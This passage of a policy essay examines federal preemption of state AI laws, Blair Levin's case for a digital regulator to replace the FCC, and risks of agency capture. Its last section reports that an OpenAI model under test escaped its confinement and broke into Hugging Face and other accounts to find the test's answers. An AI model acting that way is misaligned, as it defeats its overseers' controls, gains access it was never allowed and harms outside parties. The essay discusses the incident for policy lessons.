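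Harold Feld makes the fullest legal case against Carr in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, written for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes preemption. Section 253 protects telecommunications services, which carry a customer's messages. An AI model generates and processes information, so it is not a telecommunications service. Neither is the broadband that connects it to customers, a federal appeals court has ruled. Feld also considers "ancillary authority", the FCC's power to regulate something adjacent to its assigned duties, which the agency has used to override state regulation of internet telephone calls. But courts have refused to extend this power to what happens before or after a transmission, which is when an AI model operates.

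Carr's best chance may be a narrower argument against state rules that limit how communications providers use AI to improve their own services. An FCC inquiry asked for examples of such rules, according to Regulatory Oversight. Section 253 might apply if a state barred telephone companies from using AI to route calls and they could not run their networks without it. This argument would not help a chatbot developer facing a state safety law.

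### The executive order and its results

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. It also required the FCC to start a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce list.

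Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that Trump's attempt to preempt the states would fail because it was "clearly unconstitutional". The text of Trump's executive order doesn't support so strong a claim, because it mostly directs federal officials to sue, write reports and open proceedings, and does not itself cancel any state law. Levin's objection applies better to what an agency might do next, such as issuing an FCC rule that no statute authorizes. He was more cautious when speaking to a16z, saying only that he was not sure the order had any legal standing.

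A year later the order has not produced a ruling that settles the matter:

- **The FCC.** Its inquiry, which is mainly about obstacles to building wired networks, closed to comments on 17 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. State attorneys general objected that it reached "far beyond the FCC's authority", in a filing published by the California Attorney General. The disclosure proceeding depended on the Commerce list, which was more than a month late when Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) appeared in April. Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the main federal attempts at preemption includes no FCC decision.
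- **The courts.** The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure on Colorado, but they left the legal theory untested.
- **The FTC.** In July it voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

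*FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FCC was preparing, at AT&T's request, an order to preempt California's rules on retiring old copper telephone lines. By contrast, Levin's second argument would not by itself rule out that order, because the FCC plainly has authority over telephone service.

### What Levin would leave to the states

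Levin wants national AI rules to protect children, his first priority, and national cybersecurity standards. He told a16z that protecting children would be better done nationally than state by state. He would centralize child protection more than Trump's order, which says that the administration's proposed law must not preempt state child safety laws. Fiefia would also leave children's safety to the states, along with deepfakes and fraud, and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

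On many other subjects, Levin trusts states and localities more than he did in the 1990s. He told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that he was deeply moved by how people in Minneapolis protected their neighbours during a federal immigration crackdown, and that community broadband networks perform well. Neither example is much evidence of whether a state legislature can write a good AI law. His host, Christopher Mitchell, gave a more relevant reason to trust states: when the evidence on a harm is unclear, Minnesota and Wisconsin can try different rules and learn from the results. That works for a rule on phones in schools, but less well for an AI model whose developer releases a single version nationwide, because the strictest state's law may then determine what everyone gets.

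### The missing bargain

Levin thinks the politics have changed even more than the law. He told a16z that Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich wanted to fix a problem together, and asked whether there had been any hearings or negotiations on AI. Thierer pointed out that a House committee had considered 19 child safety bills at one hearing, and said the difficulty was getting bills "over the finish line". He doubted that a single Democrat in Congress would vote for any preemption of state AI laws.

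That already looks too pessimistic, because three Democrats have sponsored the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Scott Peters, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that researchers and civil society advocates had helped improve the first draft. This is closer to the process Levin remembers than he expected. But the bill is still a long way from passing, and the 1996 Act took years.

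Levin blames the technology industry for much of the difficulty. He told a16z that about 75 percent of the public was excited about the internet when Congress wrote the Act, while only about 25 percent now think AI is positive. Pew Research Center surveys roughly support him. In 1999, 69 percent of Americans said the internet had been a change for the better. In a survey Pew published in 2025, 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, and 24 percent expected to benefit personally. The questions differ, and the first survey came three years after the Act, so the figures show a large gap in mood but don't measure it exactly. Levin also told Fierce Network that 85 percent of the public dislikes a deal in which technology companies get rich while everyone else pays more for water and electricity. He cited no poll for that figure, so it is safer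 to treat it as rhetoric.

Levin illustrates the loss of trust by recalling that Occupy Wall Street protesters put up a small memorial when Steve Jobs died. He doubts that any technology leader commands that respect today. Distrust makes it harder to ask voters to give up state protections before they have seen the federal ones, though it does not rule out federal legislation and may even increase demand for it.

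Child safety is the most obvious thing to trade. *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting some state AI laws in return for support for child online safety legislation, but had no agreed text. Levin learned at the FCC that the most powerful argument is always about children, so he would probably recognize the tactic. The terms are likely to shift in the states' favor in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, as Smith notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Trump would still have to sign the result, and a law that let stronger state rules stand would give him little of what he sought in his order.

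## An expert agency and a national plan for AI

Even if Congress agrees on a federal AI law, Levin expects it to go out of date quickly. He told a16z that Congress struggles to write laws that stay useful for more than a year, which is why the country has bodies such as the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some of the first AI rules will also be wrong, so Levin wants a permanent staff of experts who can spot mistakes and have the legal power to correct them.

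### What the 110 rulemakings show

His evidence is the work the 1996 Act created for his own agency, the FCC. For each of the 110 rulemakings he counts, the agency had to publish a proposal, take comments, give written reasons and defend the result if someone sued. Hundt writes in the AEI volume that by May 1997, fifteen months after Clinton signed the Act, the FCC had finished everything the law required. By Levin's count, that is about seven rulemakings a month, far more than Congress could have handled itself.

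The number shows how much Congress left undecided, but not how well the FCC corrected its own mistakes. Its record on that is mixed. Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that the FCC and the Justice Department made "a huge mistake" in the early 1980s by assuming that mobile telephony could support only two companies. New competitors had to wait for the auctions of the mid-1990s, which Congress had to authorize first.

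Experts can also know about a problem for years without fixing it, as happened with the charge on telephone bills that pays for universal service. Levin's broadband team discussed reforming the charge in 2010, when the rate was 15.3 percent. No reform followed, and by early 2020 the rate had risen to 21.2 percent, as he wrote in the Benton Institute's *The National Broadband Plan at 10* (2020).

Levin makes a stronger case for the work an agency does before a law passes. When he was at the FCC, the agency spent a lot of time privately telling members of Congress what problems one wording would cause and how another might avoid them. He sees nobody in government doing that for AI, except perhaps a few people at the FTC. He says that when he testified in Congress more recently, hardly anyone asked a question to learn something.

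### Replacing the FCC

In the a16z conversation, Levin offered Thierer a deal on agencies: "I'll add one and subtract one." Congress would abolish the FCC, which Levin thinks "has outlived its usefulness", and move responsibility for spectrum to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that manages the federal government's own use of the airwaves. Congress would also create a digital regulator with real power over the industry, which the regulator would use only on some occasions.

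He had been moving towards this for years. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Looking Back on Ten Years of the National Broadband Plan* (2020), he regretted proposing many things that no part of government was responsible for. He said good ideas get carried out when an institution is judged on whether it carries them out. He thought regulating data platforms, such as Google and Facebook, might require a new institution, though he preferred enlarging an existing one because a new one takes so long to set up. The following week, in his Benton Institute essay, he recommended Harold Feld's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* as essential reading for anyone writing a new plan.

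By the end of 2025, he preferred to replace the FCC rather than enlarge it. He did not say why he had changed his mind, but his low opinion of the current FCC may have contributed. The delay that worried him in 2020 is a bigger problem for AI, which could change a lot while a new agency is still hiring staff.

Moving spectrum to the NTIA would end its fights with the FCC, which Levin complained about in 2020. But it would also put commercial licences inside a Cabinet department, which is a drawback given a fear he expressed to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. The Trump administration has argued in court that spectrum licences create no property rights, and Levin said a president could use that argument to take spectrum from a company whose executives had donated to the other party. Jamison writes in *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* that no other federal agency has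 enough expert staff to run the auctions, so he would transfer the FCC's auction staff to a technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Data first, then questions

Levin gave the FCC a long list of work to do on AI a few months after offering to abolish it. He told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that the agency's first job should be to publish accurate, timely data on the information economy. Investors get new figures every quarter, while the FCC still relies on annual reports, which he called "so paper and pen". He had much better information as a Wall Street analyst than he ever had in government, although policymakers also make billion-dollar bets. He thinks most of the data already exists and that AI could collect it, with statisticians checking the results.

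This idea also dates from 2020, when he wanted the FCC to do for broadband what the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for jobs. He acknowledged then that companies have fair reasons to resist, since reporting costs money and some figures would help their competitors.

Next, the FCC would open a series of proceedings on how its policies should change when AI dominates the economy, as voice and then broadband once did. They would cover four subjects:

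- what networks AI will need, and how to help the companies that provide them;
- how to bring those networks to everyone at a price they can afford, including schools, libraries and health care providers;
- how to deal with cybersecurity;
- how to protect children.

Levin was not sure that the FCC was the right agency to protect children, but he wanted it to ask the question because nobody else seemed to be asking it.

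He has not explained how an agency he would abolish could also become the government's "most sophisticated agency about AI". The two ideas fit best as stages. The FCC can open an inquiry without a new law, and the answers would help Congress decide what powers a digital regulator needs. That regulator could then take over the FCC's data and staff. But the FCC's authority over AI is doubtful, which limits its power to override state laws and would also make it hard to demand figures from AI developers. The inquiries might therefore produce good information about networks but very little about models.

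### The broadband plan and the harm it missed

Levin also told Fierce Network that he thinks the country needs an AI plan, and his model is the National Broadband Plan. Congress asked for that plan in February 2009. The FCC did not hire Levin until June, and he finished hiring his team of about 70 in August. They delivered the plan in March 2010, after a one-month extension.

They started by asking how to get networks everywhere, how to get everyone online, and how to use broadband to improve public services such as health care and education. They gathered facts, then published the options they were considering, and only then made recommendations. They held 36 public workshops and received about 100,000 pages of comments. Levin wrote for the Benton Institute that this saved him from more mistakes than he could remember.

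The team also asked what the biggest problem would be in ten years if the government did nothing. Levin compares this to fixing a pothole before anyone drives over it. One answer was a shortage of spectrum for mobile internet. Scott Wallsten, the plan's economics director, recalled on the Technology Policy Institute podcast that only 50 megahertz was on its way to market when the team began. The plan promoted an "incentive auction", in which television stations would give up spectrum for a share of the proceeds. Congress later authorized the auction.

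Two of the results Levin is proudest of were not in the plan. Google built fibre networks after talking to his team, which pushed other companies to upgrade theirs, and Comcast created a cheap internet service for poor households after an executive heard a talk by the team's expert on adoption. Levin does not claim that the faster networks would never have been built otherwise. As a model for AI, the plan shows how much a small team can do by asking good questions in public. But it had no power to compel anyone, and its biggest successes came from companies that wanted to build more. Companies may be less willing to cooperate voluntarily if a plan for AI calls for them to build more slowly.

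Levin told Fierce Network that one of his biggest regrets is that the plan did not discuss how the internet might harm children. Broadcasting had rules to protect them, and he thinks social media should have had more such rules. In his defence, he cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who dates the damage from about 2012, two years after the plan. His host at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance replied that critics have found errors in Haidt's science, but did not say Haidt's conclusion was wrong.

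The mistake was due partly to bad luck with timing and partly to the plan's mandate. Congress had asked how to get more people to use broadband, so the team looked mainly for ways to encourage its use. Levin wrote in 2020 that a new plan would have to be "much more regulatory". An AI plan with a mandate only to speed up adoption could easily repeat the mistake, even if it drew on many workshops.

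Hundt has a similar regret about Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He writes in the AEI volume that Congress should have repealed it or, better still, given the FCC power to restrain social media algorithms. The FCC had many experts while social media grew. Hundt thinks its existing powers might have given it some authority to protect children, but Congress had never clearly assigned it that job. A digital regulator would have the same weakness if Congress defined its job too narrowly.

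### Other ways to organize it

Thierer thinks the government already has enough capacity. He told a16z that it has 411 agencies and should make better use of them. One candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Several bills would give it more authority, and Thierer said he was open to discussing them. Levin answered that the existing capacity was scattered and that Congress had never given the centre a mandate. The two disagree less than they seem to, because a Commerce office with a mandate, a budget and power over AI companies would effectively be a digital regulator.

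Thierer (2026) took a firmer position on the FCC, warning Congress that the agency could turn into a "Federal Computer Commission" and proposing to end most of its old rules after two or three years. The FTC and the Justice Department would then handle competition and harm to consumers.

Jamison also wants to abolish the FCC, but without replacing it with a new regulator. He thinks the telephone monopolies and scarce broadcast channels that justified the agency are gone, and that NIST could approve radio equipment and the FTC could protect consumers. In the AEI volume, he objects that an AI commission would write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry in place. The 1996 Act's separate rules for local calls, long distance and cable support his objection, because those categories soon stopped making sense. But Congress wrote the categories into the statute, so they also support Levin's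 view that an agency should be able to revise the details.

Hundt proposes the agency that Jamison objects to, a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission. His nine reasons for it, given in the same volume, range from lost jobs and data centres to competition with China. Levin commented on a draft but does not necessarily endorse all of it. Hundt adds in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026) that AI companies themselves need a single expert body to deal with. By a count he got from Anthropic's Claude, about a dozen agencies now have named roles in AI policy, and more than a dozen congressional committees oversee some part of it.

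In the most recent proposal, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that make every later change to their code harder. By analogy, the government builds up regulatory debt when it handles new technology with laws written for something else. Congress never dealt with data brokers, cloud computing or app stores, and AI now depends on all three. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection across these markets.

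They also explain why a self-regulatory body would not be enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it. An AI version would have no such laws or supervisor unless Congress created them first.

The government is already regulating AI without a dedicated agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than ordinary rulemaking. These interventions weaken the objection that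 a digital regulator would bring government into a field it now leaves alone.

### Capture and presidential control

An expert agency may serve the companies it regulates, or the president, instead of the public. Levin remembers a lobbyist who asked him for a level playing field but wanted it to favor the lobbyist's own side. The FCC of the 1990s had some protection against industry influence, because a rule that hurt the Baby Bells usually helped the long-distance companies, and both sides could afford good lawyers. An AI safety rule might cost every leading developer money and have no rich company to argue for it. An AI agency would also have to learn about the technology from the few firms that build it.

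Even a long-established commission can look too close to a company. Olivia Trusty, an FCC commissioner, accepted gala tickets worth more than $12,000 from Paramount in December 2025, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Five months earlier, she had cast a decisive vote for Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance. Because the gift came after the vote, it does not prove that Paramount bought her vote, but it does not help public trust.

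Presidential control is now the harder problem. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress stop presidents from firing members of the FTC without good cause. Levin predicted to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that the Court would overturn that decision, and said this would be very bad for business. The Court did overturn it in *Slaughter*, ruling that the president may remove any member of a multimember commission, as Hundt explained in July 2026.

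Hundt worries more about the loss of bipartisanship than the loss of independence. Only two of the five commissioners in his time were Clinton supporters, so he had to persuade the others, and nearly every vote was unanimous. Unanimity also made it harder for a court to overturn the FCC's decisions. If a president can fire commissioners from the other party, the chair has little reason to compromise with them.

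The FCC had become more partisan well before the ruling. Jamison cites Wallsten's finding that 26 percent of votes split along party lines under Tom Wheeler, compared with 8 percent under other Democratic chairs and 4 percent under Republican chairs between 1994 and 2016. Jamison, a harsh critic of the agency, found no evidence that Hundt had compromised its integrity, and reports that staff thought its leadership was unusually good. Levin may therefore be generalizing from one of the FCC's best periods.

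This weakens his argument about correcting mistakes. He wants an agency to change its rules when the evidence changes, but if it changes them because a new president has taken office, companies face the instability he complains about. Congress could limit the president's influence by writing a more detailed statute, but Levin doubts that it can write details that last. Public comments, written reasons and court review would still restrain a digital regulator. Even so, lawmakers should give it only powers they would trust a president of the other party to use.

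### A model breaks out of its test

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ramzanali described the incident to a Senate subcommittee that month. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the model's safeguards for an internal test. The model got past the controls meant to confine it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had also breached at least four other outside accounts.

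Most of the rules Levin is proud of would not have helped, because they set the terms on which one company had to deal with another, such as the price of completing a call. The harm came from what the product did, not from Hugging Face refusing to deal with OpenAI or OpenAI overcharging anyone.

Levin's data agenda would have been more useful if it had covered AI incidents. Ramzanali asked the senators to investigate because the facts were still unclear. A regulator required to collect incident reports could have started investigating at once. Its work would have come too late to stop this breach but would help prevent another.

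FCC equipment approval is a closer precedent. Before a company can sell most devices that emit radio signals, it must show that they meet technical limits, so that one person's device does not disrupt another's. The rule covers how a product behaves and protects people who never bought it. Ramzanali's proposal to require government testing of AI models before release follows similar logic.

But OpenAI had not released this model. The testing itself was dangerous, so a check before release would have come too late. Unlike a radio, which behaves much the same in the laboratory and in a customer's home, a model behaves differently depending on its instructions, tools and safeguards. Approving a finished product would therefore have revealed little about a version with the safeguards turned down.

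The FCC's experimental licences are an even closer parallel. They let a company test an unapproved transmitter as long as it does not interfere with licensed users, and the company must stop if it does. A similar rule for AI could let developers test dangerous abilities only in systems cut off from the internet, monitored by someone who can shut the test down. Ramzanali says OpenAI could have isolated its test this way and should have monitored it more actively.

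Network security rules are another precedent. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into at least eight American carriers, largely by using stolen passwords and known flaws that nobody had fixed. In January 2025 the FCC required carriers to secure their networks. That put the duty on the likely victims, which in AI would be companies like Hugging Face. The developer running the test would need a separate duty to keep the model contained. The precedent is also a warning about agencies, because the FCC reversed its policy in November 2025, after a change of president, and went back to relying on voluntary commitments.

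Cybersecurity is among Levin's priorities, but he does not seem to have addressed catastrophic risk, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or that humans can no longer control. Hundt does mention engineered viruses and AI that might "escape all human agency" in the first of his nine reasons for an AI commission.

The omission matters because Levin's main argument for an agency is that it can correct its mistakes. When the FCC set a price too high, callers overpaid until it lowered the price. If a regulator is too lax about a model that can help start a pandemic, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. For risks like that, Levin's approach to the broadband plan is a better guide than his 110 rulemakings, because his team looked ahead for the worst problem of the next decade. He wrote for the Benton Institute that nobody in politics gets credit for avoiding a crisis,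 but that planners should try to anyway.
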